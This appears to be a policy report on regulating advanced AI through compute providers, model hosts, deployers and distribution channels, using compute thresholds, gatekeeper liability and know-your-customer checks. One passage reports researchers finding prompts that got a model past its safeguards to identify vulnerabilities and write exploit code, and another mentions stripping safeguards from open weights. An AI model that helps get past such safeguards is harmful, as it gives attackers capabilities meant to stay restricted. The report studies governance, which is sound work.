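# Regulating AI through compute providers, model hosts, deployers and distribution channels when developers are too many to list

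## How AI rules came to name developers, and how the list grows too long

Governments that regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models mostly do so through the organisations that train them. The European Union's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois each set a test, based chiefly on the amount of computing used to train a model, and put duties on whoever trained a model that meets it. In practice, these tests have produced a short list of well-known companies.

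The list of developers may grow long, and it may stop matching the models that matter. The usual fallback is to place duties on the businesses that help get a model to users: companies that rent out computing power, websites that store model files, firms that run models or build products on them, and the app stores and payment firms used to sell those products. Whether regulators need this fallback depends on how the list came about and what could make it fail.

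### From training run to user

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a computer processes enormous quantities of text, images or code and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. The organisation or person that trains a model from the start is its **developer**. Developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China.

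Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. A developer without enough of its own rents them from a **compute provider**, a company that gives others access to AI chips, usually by selling time in a data centre. The work is measured in **FLOP**, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A training run of 10^25 FLOP involves 10 trillion trillion of these operations.

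After training a model, the developer can keep the weights on machines that it or its business partners control and sell access to the outputs. Or it can release **open weights**, which means publishing the parameters for anyone to download and run. People usually download open weights from a **model host**, a platform such as Hugging Face that distributes model files. Anyone who has the files can then become a **downstream modifier**, someone who changes an existing model and uses it or passes it on. One way to change a model is to train it further, or fine-tune it, which costs far less than building one from scratch.

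An **inference service** runs a model on its own machines and returns the outputs to users, though some open models are small enough to run on a user's own computer. A **deployer** is an organisation that uses a model in a product, service or internal process, such as a bank that puts one behind its customer chat or a hospital that uses one to draft letters. A **distribution channel**, such as an app store, payment processor or search engine, brings the product to its users.

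An **intermediary** is any of these actors between developer and user on whom a law can place a duty. A **chokepoint** is an intermediary that handles much of an activity and can observe and stop it. Many intermediaries are not chokepoints. One company can also have several roles. Google trains models, rents out chips, runs models for other companies and operates an app store.

### Why the first rules went to developers

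When legislators began writing rules for advanced models, only a few companies were developing them. The Brookings Institution estimated that California's law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Companies of that size can pay for testing and legal work. Unlike later actors, they can also examine a model before anyone else has it, retrain it, or decide not to release it.

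The duties in California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, assume that the regulated company built the model. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model, and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. A data centre or an app store could do little of this for a model that somebody else built.

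A regulator still needs a way to tell which developers matter, preferably before a model causes harm. The common answer is a **compute threshold**, an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and is easier to quantify than the other ingredients of AI development. The threshold works as a first filter, and closer scrutiny can follow. A developer can also estimate its training compute in advance, since it has to plan and pay for the run.

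| Law | Training compute above | Revenue test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year |

The EU threshold identifies general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose providers have had extra obligations since August 2025. The three American laws use nearly identical definitions. They define a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue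 in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the obligations. In the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, even the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

New York and Illinois also turn the definition into a register. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that gives its business names, addresses, main owners and three points of contact. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, contains a similar requirement from January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state's emergency management agency will publish a list of the developers that file, and from 2028 those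 developers must hire independent auditors every year.

These laws deliberately exclude most of the intermediaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that companies are not frontier developers under New York law if they only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them.

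Legislators also narrowed the lists on the way to enactment. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53's sponsors responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropping models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation. New York's original act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute. The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A laboratory with rich investors and few customers would have met the spending test, but it can now train a frontier model with only the lighter duties.

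California's legislature recognised that the resulting list might go out of date. In SB 53's opening findings, it wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need additional legislation. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. It can only recommend changes, so any revision needs a new statute.

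### What a government can do with a name and address

In June 2026 the US government showed how much control it has over AI models when it knows who develops them. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order immediately barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

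The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified some software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, though it had an obvious interest in doing so. In its own tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities.

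The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, which by its account blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that these included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear which changes had met the Commerce Department's concerns, particularly about foreign nationals. It also reported that OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after a government request.

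One letter to one company thus removed a product from users around the world, and the company then repaired the product. The order was about foreigners, but it cut off Americans too. It worked because the weights had never left machines controlled by Anthropic and its cloud partners. Moonshot, by contrast, released Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, two predecessors of the Kimi model in Anthropic's comparison, as open weights. A similar letter to Moonshot about either of those models would have left every downloaded copy running.

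A list of developers can fail in four ways. More developers can cross a fixed threshold. Better training methods can produce capable models that fall below the threshold. People can modify weights that someone else published. And a developer can be anonymous or beyond the reach of the law.

### More developers above a fixed threshold

The computing used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year, so a threshold that covered one or two models when legislators chose it soon covers dozens. Kumar and Manning tried to estimate how many models would be covered, starting with a forecast of all the computing the world will devote to AI. They combined two estimates of its annual growth. Training compute for models in a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI rose 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023, while a separate forecast based on chip supply and company spending gave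 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher and arrived at about 4.1-fold.

Next they assumed that 40% of this computing goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for users. They then divided the training budget among runs of different sizes, following a fairly regular pattern in the historical data. When runs are sorted into size classes, each ten times larger than the one below, each class receives roughly ten times as much total compute as the one below it. About 90% of all training compute therefore goes to runs within a factor of ten of the largest. They let the largest single run's share vary between 5% and 50% of the year's total. A computer program filled each size class with randomly drawn models until the budget ran out, counted the models above each threshold,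 and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Released models above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

The figures are running totals. Each cell gives the median forecast, followed in brackets by the range containing 90% of simulated outcomes. At the European threshold, the median forecast rises by 32 models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028, so the number added each year grows even though percentage growth slows. For comparison, Kumar and Manning cite an April 2025 count by Epoch AI, which found about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26.

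The test of the forecast against past data supports it less than it appears to, because the forecasters tested the model on 2020 to 2023 after fitting it to data from 2017 to 2023. Every observed count in the test years fell inside their 90% ranges, which they regard as considerable evidence for the model. Some parameters rest on about six data points. Epoch's database also includes only notable models, which lowers the medians.

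A model above the threshold does not always fall under the law. The EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose AI. However, the forecast leaves out companies that modify existing models, which may also come under the rules. The totals count every model that ever met the threshold, including old ones that hardly anyone still uses, so they overstate a regulator's workload in a given year.

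Kumar and Manning also looked at a threshold that moves with the field. If a rule covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest yet trained, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. A little algebra shows why. Let *T* be a year's total training compute and *s* the share of the largest run, so that the largest run uses *sT*. Suppose the runs within a factor of ten of it have an average size of *a* times the largest. They share about 0.9*T* between them, so their number is roughly

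0.9*T* / (*a* × *sT*) = 0.9 / (*as*).

The world's total training compute cancels out of the formula, so its growth doesn't change the count. With *s* at 0.16, the middle of the paper's range on a logarithmic scale, and run sizes spread evenly on that scale, which makes *a* about 0.39, the formula gives a count of about 15. The count depends on how evenly developers share the compute, and it would rise if many of them began to train at similar scale. The stability also has a drawback, since a model that was dangerous last year is just as dangerous after others surpass it.

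All these figures count models, but the laws put their duties on developers, who are far fewer. Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmark tests into a single scale. In Epoch AI's table with data to December 2025, the 35 models that score 140 or more come from just seven developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Lowering the cut-off to 130 raises the number of developers only to ten, adding Meta, Microsoft and the French company Mistral.

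The ratio of five models per developer is rough, and it is based on test scores, whereas the laws use compute. If it held until the end of 2028, 165 models above 10^25 FLOP would mean about 33 developers, and the upper figure of 306 would mean about 61. Financial regulators supervise far more firms than that. Growth in numbers alone would strain a small AI office, but it seems unlikely to make a list of developers unworkable this decade. New entrants could change the ratio, since a newcomer with one large model adds one name to the list, just as Google does with ten.

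### Capable models below the threshold

A compute threshold assumes that dangerous capabilities need a lot of compute. Over time they need less, because researchers find better designs, cleaner data and better training methods. Achieving the same performance with fewer operations is called algorithmic efficiency. If a capability first requires *C* FLOP and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, it requires *C* / *g*^*t* FLOP after *t* years.

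If a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, and efficiency improves threefold a year, the same capability needs about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. That is just above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the requirement falls below it about a month later. The threefold rate is an illustrative assumption. The fall from 10^26 to 10^25 would take about three years and four months at a twofold rate, and one year at a tenfold rate.

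Epoch AI's index scores include an example of a model catching up within a year with one fifteen times its size. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, scores 127.7. Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 27B, released eight months later with 27 billion parameters, scores 130.7. The margins of error overlap, so the smaller model may be no better than the larger. Training compute also depends on the amount of data, so the difference in parameters is an imperfect guide to the difference in compute.

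Distillation can also keep a model below the threshold. A developer uses a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The definitions in the amended act do not mention distilled models.

A regulator could respond to efficiency gains by lowering the threshold each year, but that would lengthen the list. In Kumar and Manning's historical data, the database held 4 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. The true figures at the lower levels are probably higher, since small models are less likely to enter a database of notable ones. As efficiency improves, capable models fall below a fixed threshold, while lowering it brings in many more developers, most of them smaller and less able to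 bear the cost. This makes the list's growth harder to manage than the previous section suggested.

### Modified copies of open weights

A compute threshold, whether fixed or falling, works poorly for people who do almost no training themselves. A downstream modifier can download a powerful model and retrain it for a new purpose, such as improving its legal drafting or removing its safeguards. The original developer has already used nearly all the compute.

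The American statutes leave a gap when someone modifies an openly released model. Under SB 53, publishing weights for others to use or modify counts as deploying the model, so the original developer must issue a transparency report with an open release. The modified copy is probably still a "frontier model", because the compute count includes the original training run. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. On the natural reading, this excludes someone who only fine-tunes another company's weights for a few days. New York's law uses the same wording.

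How serious this is depends on how good open models become, and how soon. One way to measure their lag behind closed models is to find, for each leading closed model in Epoch AI's table, the first open-weight model with an equal or higher score.

| Closed model | Release | First open-weight model to match its score | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 16 months |
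| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 4 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Phi-4 | December 2024 | 6 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | None by mid-December 2025 | – | Over 8 months |

The lag shortened sharply after GPT-4 and then lengthened again. The scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, which could move some of these dates by months. A single index is also a poor measure of a specific danger, such as skill in cyberattacks. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, uses a lag of six months. It also cites the Stanford AI Index, which puts the best closed model 3.3% ahead of the best open one on a leaderboard of user preferences. These figures suggest a lag of between six months and a year, though the table stops at the end of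 2025.

The lag gives regulators time to act. While a capability exists only in closed models, an order like the one Anthropic received can still withdraw it. Once an open model catches up, any number of people can run and alter the capability, and most of them have never trained a model from scratch. CEPS hopes defenders could use the interval to repair their systems, but cautions that early access to Mythos went to companies as large as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia.

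### Developers whom no order reaches

Some developers meet every test for coverage under the law but remain out of its reach. New York's register depends on companies supplying their names, owners and contacts, which an anonymous group uploading files under a pseudonym won't provide. Illinois can charge an unregistered large developer $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue and hard to collect from one with no office or assets in the United States. The open-weight models that score 140 or more in Epoch AI's table all come from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

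The EU AI Act tries to cover foreign and open-source developers. A developer outside the Union that places a general-purpose model on the European market must appoint an authorised representative there, and open-source models lose their partial exemption from the Act once they are classed as a systemic risk. CEPS argues that DeepSeek has shown the limits of these rules. After the company launched its chatbot in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations and Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but the weights remained free to download, including from Hugging Face.

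The Italian and American governments both acted within days, but with different results. The American order removed Fable 5 everywhere, because its developer held the only weights and answered to the American government. Italy's ban stopped an app in one country and left the model in circulation. An authorised representative would have given the Italian authorities someone to contact, but could not have recalled files already on other people's machines. CEPS concludes that the EU should put obligations on GitHub and Hugging Face, the platforms through which such files pass. It concedes that the files also spread through mirror sites and torrents, which no single platform controls.

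## What makes an intermediary worth regulating

A duty on GitHub and Hugging Face could be worthwhile despite mirror sites and torrents if most downloads pass through the two platforms, the platforms can recognise a dangerous file, and few users look elsewhere once they remove it. Lawyers and economists have studied the same problem in finance, food safety and online commerce, and their work can help us compare the intermediaries in AI.

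### Third parties as enforcers

The law sometimes penalises people who did not commit an offence but could have prevented it. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when it should. It defines gatekeeper liability as falling on private parties who can "disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers". Accountants and lawyers, for example, can be responsible for their clients' frauds. An accountant can refuse to sign a dishonest client's accounts, and the client then struggles to raise money.

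Kraakman gave four conditions for this strategy to succeed:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
- The gatekeepers have too little private reason to prevent it anyway.
- The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers they could use.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

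Direct penalties work against some AI developers. The US government could order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, so a duty on Anthropic's cloud partners would have added little. The case for gatekeeping is stronger when an anonymous group strips the safeguards from an open model and uploads the result, because penalties are unlikely to reach the group.

Private incentives also look weak when the victims are not the intermediary's customers. If someone uses an inference service to prepare a cyberattack, the company attacked is probably not a customer of that service. Spier and Van Loo (2025) review economic research on online platforms in *Foundations for Platform Liability* and point out that a platform has no financial incentive to avoid harming people outside its network. Bad publicity may give the service some incentive, but only if the public learns which service the attacker used.

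The reliability of prevention and the cost of detection vary by intermediary. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), an essay from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, doubts that policymakers can often determine either. It argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, combined with penalties on the wrongdoers, it is more cost-effective than any alternative. The essay is about corporate wrongdoing, where the authorities can usually find the company and its managers. Gatekeeper liability meets this test more easily when the wrongdoer is out of reach, because the main alternative is then to do nothing.

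Liability is only one way to recruit a third party. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship between a regulator, an intermediary and a target, the party whose behaviour the regulator wants to change. The intermediary may be a paid auditor, a campaign group or another public body. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has too few inspectors to check all imported food, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors.

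Regulators turn to intermediaries for practical capacity, expertise, independence from the companies being regulated, and legitimacy in the eyes of those affected. A cloud company has plenty of capacity, but it may have little independence from a developer that is one of its largest customers. Lack of independence has undermined this kind of regulation before. Credit rating agencies earned large profits before the financial crisis while failing to identify risky investments, and private auditors certified a factory in Karachi shortly before a fire killed workers there in 2012.

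### Five tests for a chokepoint

Kraakman's requirements of reliable prevention and affordable detection lead to five questions that a regulator can ask about any intermediary:

1. Do a few firms carry most of the activity?
2. Can those firms see the relevant facts?
3. Can they act on what they see?
4. Would users find it hard to go elsewhere?
5. Are the firms' interests compatible with enforcement?

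Concentration makes supervision practical, because a regulator can inspect three companies every year but not three thousand. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (April 2024), Allison and Triolo put the combined share of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud at about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure. That market includes ordinary web servers as well as AI chips. Market share can also mislead because a customer who wants to avoid scrutiny will probably choose one of the smaller firms in the remaining third.

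What a firm needs to see depends on the rule. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that compute providers could probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell whether a customer is training a large model, and how much computing the run has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers could not confirm what the training data contained or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. The same provider might therefore see enough for a rule about the size of training runs but not for one about their content.

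An intermediary has to be able to prevent harm, or at least make it harder, by acting on what it knows. Large platforms can do this at scale. Spier and Van Loo report that Facebook disables more than a billion accounts a year, largely through automated processes. For AI, the effect of acting depends largely on whether the user needs a continuing service. An inference service can cut a user off from the model by closing their account, but a model host that deletes a file only prevents further downloads.

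Users who lose access may switch to another supplier or country, or use their own machines. Heim and colleagues warn that AI activity could move to places with weaker oversight unless several countries adopt similar rules. Switching is harder for some users than others. A developer in the middle of a training run on thousands of chips would have to find equivalent capacity and transfer its data, while someone who wants another copy of a popular model may be able to find one with a web search.

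A firm that passes all these tests may still prefer not to enforce a rule. Twitter had the means to moderate content, but it cut moderation sharply after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. In AI, many leading developers run their own data centres or have close partnerships with cloud companies, as OpenAI has with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. A compute provider might therefore have to report a violation by its own parent company or by a company it has invested in.

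Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress in *Enriching the RIT framework* that it also matters who chooses the intermediary. The Illinois law has developers hire their own auditors, who may worry about losing next year's contract if their report is harsh. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) discusses a similar weakness in corporate law, where prosecutors are more lenient with companies that relied on outside experts. It recommends granting that leniency only when the experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to make their work transparent.

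Conflicting interests are probably the easiest of the five for a legislature to correct, because it can make inaction cost an intermediary more than enforcement. It can also improve visibility by requiring firms to keep better records. But it can do much less about users who switch to other suppliers, since a national law has little effect on those abroad.

### Firms that are merely easy to sue

Victims and regulators look for a defendant with money and a known address, especially when the wrongdoer has neither. Spier and Van Loo see this as one reason to hold platforms liable, but they also want courts to consider whether the platform could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost. A firm that could not have done so may be able to compensate the victim, but it would not learn how to prevent the next case by paying.

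A manufacturer that sold chips to a data centre three years ago has an office, assets and lawyers, but it usually can't tell which model is running on those chips or switch them off. If courts made it pay for every misuse, it could only raise its prices or sell fewer chips. That might reduce harm by making all computing more expensive, but hospitals and weather forecasters would pay the same surcharge as criminals.

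An internet service provider is a plausible enforcer because it can disconnect a customer whose machine is spreading malicious software. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) questioned why American providers were largely immune from liability for worms and viruses. The comparison is useful for AI because both cases involve harmful files that people other than the intermediary create and copy.

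### Estimating how much a duty would cover

Four shares give a rough estimate of what a duty on an intermediary would achieve:

coverage = share passing through the intermediary × share it can recognise × share it acts on × share that does not move elsewhere

Each share applies to the cases left after the previous step. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of harmful uses of open models begin with a download from a regulated host. The hosts recognise half of these downloads and block 90% of those they recognise. If nobody moves elsewhere, the duty covers

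0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.36.

Out of 100 harmful uses, 80 pass through the hosts, which recognise 40 and block 36. If half the blocked users then find the model somewhere else, the duty prevents 18 harmful uses and coverage falls to 0.18.

The product also shows where extra effort would help most. In the version where nobody moves, persuading the hosts to block everything they recognise would raise coverage only from 0.36 to 0.40, while improving recognition from 50% to 80% would raise it to about 0.58. A regulator in this position should fund better detection before raising the fines for ignoring a known problem.

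An average can hide differences between users. Skilled offenders are harder to recognise and more likely to know where else to look, so the 18 cases may involve mostly careless people. That result would still be worthwhile for a harm that many people commit on a small scale, such as making fake sexual images, but much less reassuring for an attack that needs only one capable person. A regulator also cannot add up the coverage of several intermediaries, because, as *Multiple Gatekeepers* explains, the deterrent effect of each can depend on the others.

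Coverage doesn't measure the harm from mistakes, which can be large when harmful uses are rare. Suppose a service has a million customers, of whom 100 intend serious harm. A check that flags half of the 100 and 1% of everyone else would flag 50 dangerous customers and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct. If the service closes every flagged account, thousands of innocent customers lose access through a private decision they may be unable to challenge. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) warns that badly designed duties of this kind give companies "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

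### What a firm must know before it is liable

Every liability rule includes a **knowledge standard**, which sets what an intermediary must know, or ought to have known, before it is liable. This standard affects how hard firms look for problems and how readily they remove things. The table compares four standards by the behaviour they encourage in a firm trying to keep its costs down.

| Standard | The firm is liable if | It checks | It ignores | It removes |
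|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Harm occurs, whatever care it took | Wherever checking costs less than the expected damages | Risks that cost more to find than to pay for | Harmful items, and doubtful ones that earn little |
| Negligence | It took less than reasonable care | What a court would expect of a careful firm | Risks beyond that standard | What reasonable checks reveal |
| Liability after notice | It fails to act on a complaint | The complaints it receives | Anything nobody reports | Most items that attract complaints |
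| Actual knowledge | It knew about the problem | As little as possible | Suspicions it has not confirmed | What it cannot deny knowing about |

Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide what a reasonable firm would have done. That question is difficult, so avoiding it is an advantage when detection technology changes quickly. Strict liability also leads to more lawsuits, because victims can win without showing that the firm was at fault. Spier and Van Loo think it could suit activities that remain very dangerous even when everyone takes care. The usual legal example is blasting with explosives. They prefer a fault-based rule where reasonable care would normally prevent the harm.

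The main danger of strict liability is that a firm pays for the harm an item causes but receives little of its benefit. Society is better off without the item only if the harm to bystanders exceeds the benefit to everyone else. Suppose a model on a hosting platform causes $10 of harm and provides $30 of benefit, while the platform earns $1 from it. The model should stay, but a platform liable for the full $10 would remove it. Spier and Van Loo show that making the platform liable for the net harm, meaning harm minus benefit, would correct the incentive. A court would find it difficult to apply this rule to an open model, whose users are scattered and mostly unknown.

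Economists disagree about how far negligence solves this. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, find that both negligence and strict liability can lead platforms to take efficient precautions, though strict liability does more to keep the overall volume of activity efficient. Grimmelmann and Zhang (2023), in *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability*, compare liability rules for content. According to Spier and Van Loo, their model shows that both standards can cause platforms to remove too much.

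A notice rule is cheap to comply with because a firm can wait for complaints. Copyright law uses this approach, and Spier and Van Loo consider it appropriate where platforms would struggle to detect violations themselves. But a notice rule encourages firms to accept weak complaints, because removing a lawful item usually costs them less than defending it. It also relies on victims knowing what to report. A person may come across a fake image of herself, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack will seldom know which model wrote the malicious code, let alone which website distributed that model.

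An actual-knowledge rule can reward a firm for not looking for problems. In two early American cases, *Cubby v. CompuServe* and *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, the courts gave great weight to whether an online service edited what its users posted. A service that tried to remove harmful material could therefore increase its legal risk. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most liability for their users' content. Wu's *Collateral Censorship* (2011) notes that courts have applied this immunity even after a service received notice of the problem. Thompson's *Beyond Gatekeeping* (2015) objects that immunity removes the incentive to respond to complaints.

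Thompson proposes judging intermediaries by how carefully they reached their decisions and forgiving honest mistakes, much as defamation law can protect journalists who tried responsibly to get a story right. This version of negligence seems the best fit for most AI intermediaries, because it is often uncertain whether a model file is dangerous, and a host that ran sensible checks should not be liable for every error. The legislature or regulator would still need to say which checks it expects. Otherwise, firms would find out only through lawsuits, perhaps years after the harm.

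### Customer checks in banking

Banks already act as enforcers. A **know-your-customer (KYC) duty** requires a firm to find out who a customer is and, in stronger forms, what the customer does with the service. Under international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, banks verify identities, keep records and act to stop illicit transfers. Many countries also require them to report suspicious transactions. Allison and Triolo describe this system as the model for American proposals to make cloud companies check their customers.

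Some costs of these checks, such as software and staff training, are unlikely to shrink in proportion to a firm's size. KYC duties for AI could therefore help the biggest cloud companies take business from smaller rivals. That would make the market easier to supervise but less competitive.

Decades of customer checks by banks seem to have done more to help investigators than to block the flow of criminal money. The same study surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% had used the banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%, according to *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows Resulting from Drug Trafficking and Other Transnational Organized Crimes* (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, 2011). That estimate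 is old and rough, since nobody can observe all criminal money, and it misses the crimes that people abandon because they cannot bank the proceeds.

Banks have an advantage that model hosts lack. A bank balance is an entry in the bank's own records, so the bank can freeze it. A customer who sends money to someone else also no longer has it. Criminals who want to spend or invest large sums usually have to use the financial system repeatedly, so banks get several chances to notice them.

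Model files are different because the host keeps its copy after a download, and the recipient can make any number of others without asking anyone. If 1,000 people pass an identity check and one of them reposts the file, anyone else can get it without one. The host may know who downloaded the first copies, but it can't disable them or see who has copies now.

The comparison with banking works better for compute providers and inference services, because their customers must keep returning. A provider can review an account over weeks or months and end the service if it finds a problem. Dependence on providers also limits what people can do with the largest open models. Anyone can copy the files, but most people do not own machines powerful enough to run them, and those who rent the machines are customers whom the provider can review and cut off.

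## What compute providers can see and stop

A compute provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a company that has sold a chip no longer controls it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its proposal on this difference. US export controls at the time restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese organisations could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a ban on renting, which they thought would drive customers to suppliers outside the United States. They instead proposed that American providers check their largest customers, both foreign and domestic.

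The scheme would apply above a compute threshold. They suggested starting at roughly the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and reviewing the figure regularly. A customer above the threshold would have to name its directors and its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing was for, and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government, such as a company with unexplained funding or one asking for far more computing than leading models need.

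Providers would also set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and end access if a customer reached the threshold without completing the checks. Warnings leave less time for checks when a customer uses more chips. If a run takes 100 days to reach the threshold, the 80% warning comes 20 days before, but with ten times as many chips it comes two days before. Completing the checks when the customer places the order is therefore safer. It should also be practical, because orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and usually involve negotiations with a sales team.

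### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues extended the idea beyond customer checks in 2024. They proposed four roles for compute providers:

- **Securing:** protecting model weights and other customer data from theft, with measures such as guards, access controls and firewalls.
- **Record keeping:** storing information about customers and their use of the chips, so that investigators can trace a model after an incident.
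- **Verifying:** actively checking who a customer is, what kind of work the chips are doing and how much of it.
- **Enforcing:** refusing, reducing or ending service when a customer breaks a rule.

Providers already do much of this for commercial reasons. They protect their buildings and networks, though Heim and colleagues doubt that their usual security would stop state-backed hackers. They keep detailed records for billing and fixing faults, and they can suspend an account whenever they like. Verification is harder, and enforcement depends on it because a provider can only act against violations it knows about.

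To verify a customer's identity, providers usually have a name, payment details and internet addresses, and sometimes a government identity document. Customers can falsify much of this or hide behind a shell company. For the few customers who want enough chips to train a leading model, Heim and colleagues suggest the enhanced checks that banks use for high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. These checks would be a reasonable expense on an order worth millions of dollars, but not on a student's rental of eight chips.

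### Counting FLOP from the bill

After establishing who the customer is, a provider can estimate how much computing it has used. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The simplest version needs only the billing records and the chip's specifications:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that is reached in use. It is well below 100% in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Peak speed multiplied by utilisation gives the chip's actual speed.

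Take Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, and assume that it delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. A training run of 10^25 FLOP then needs

10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or about 6.9 million chip-hours. A developer could get these from some 2,900 chips in 100 days. The table applies the same calculation to the American threshold and to a fine-tune of 10^21 FLOP, with an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour.

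| Work | FLOP | Chip-hours | Chips and time | Cost |
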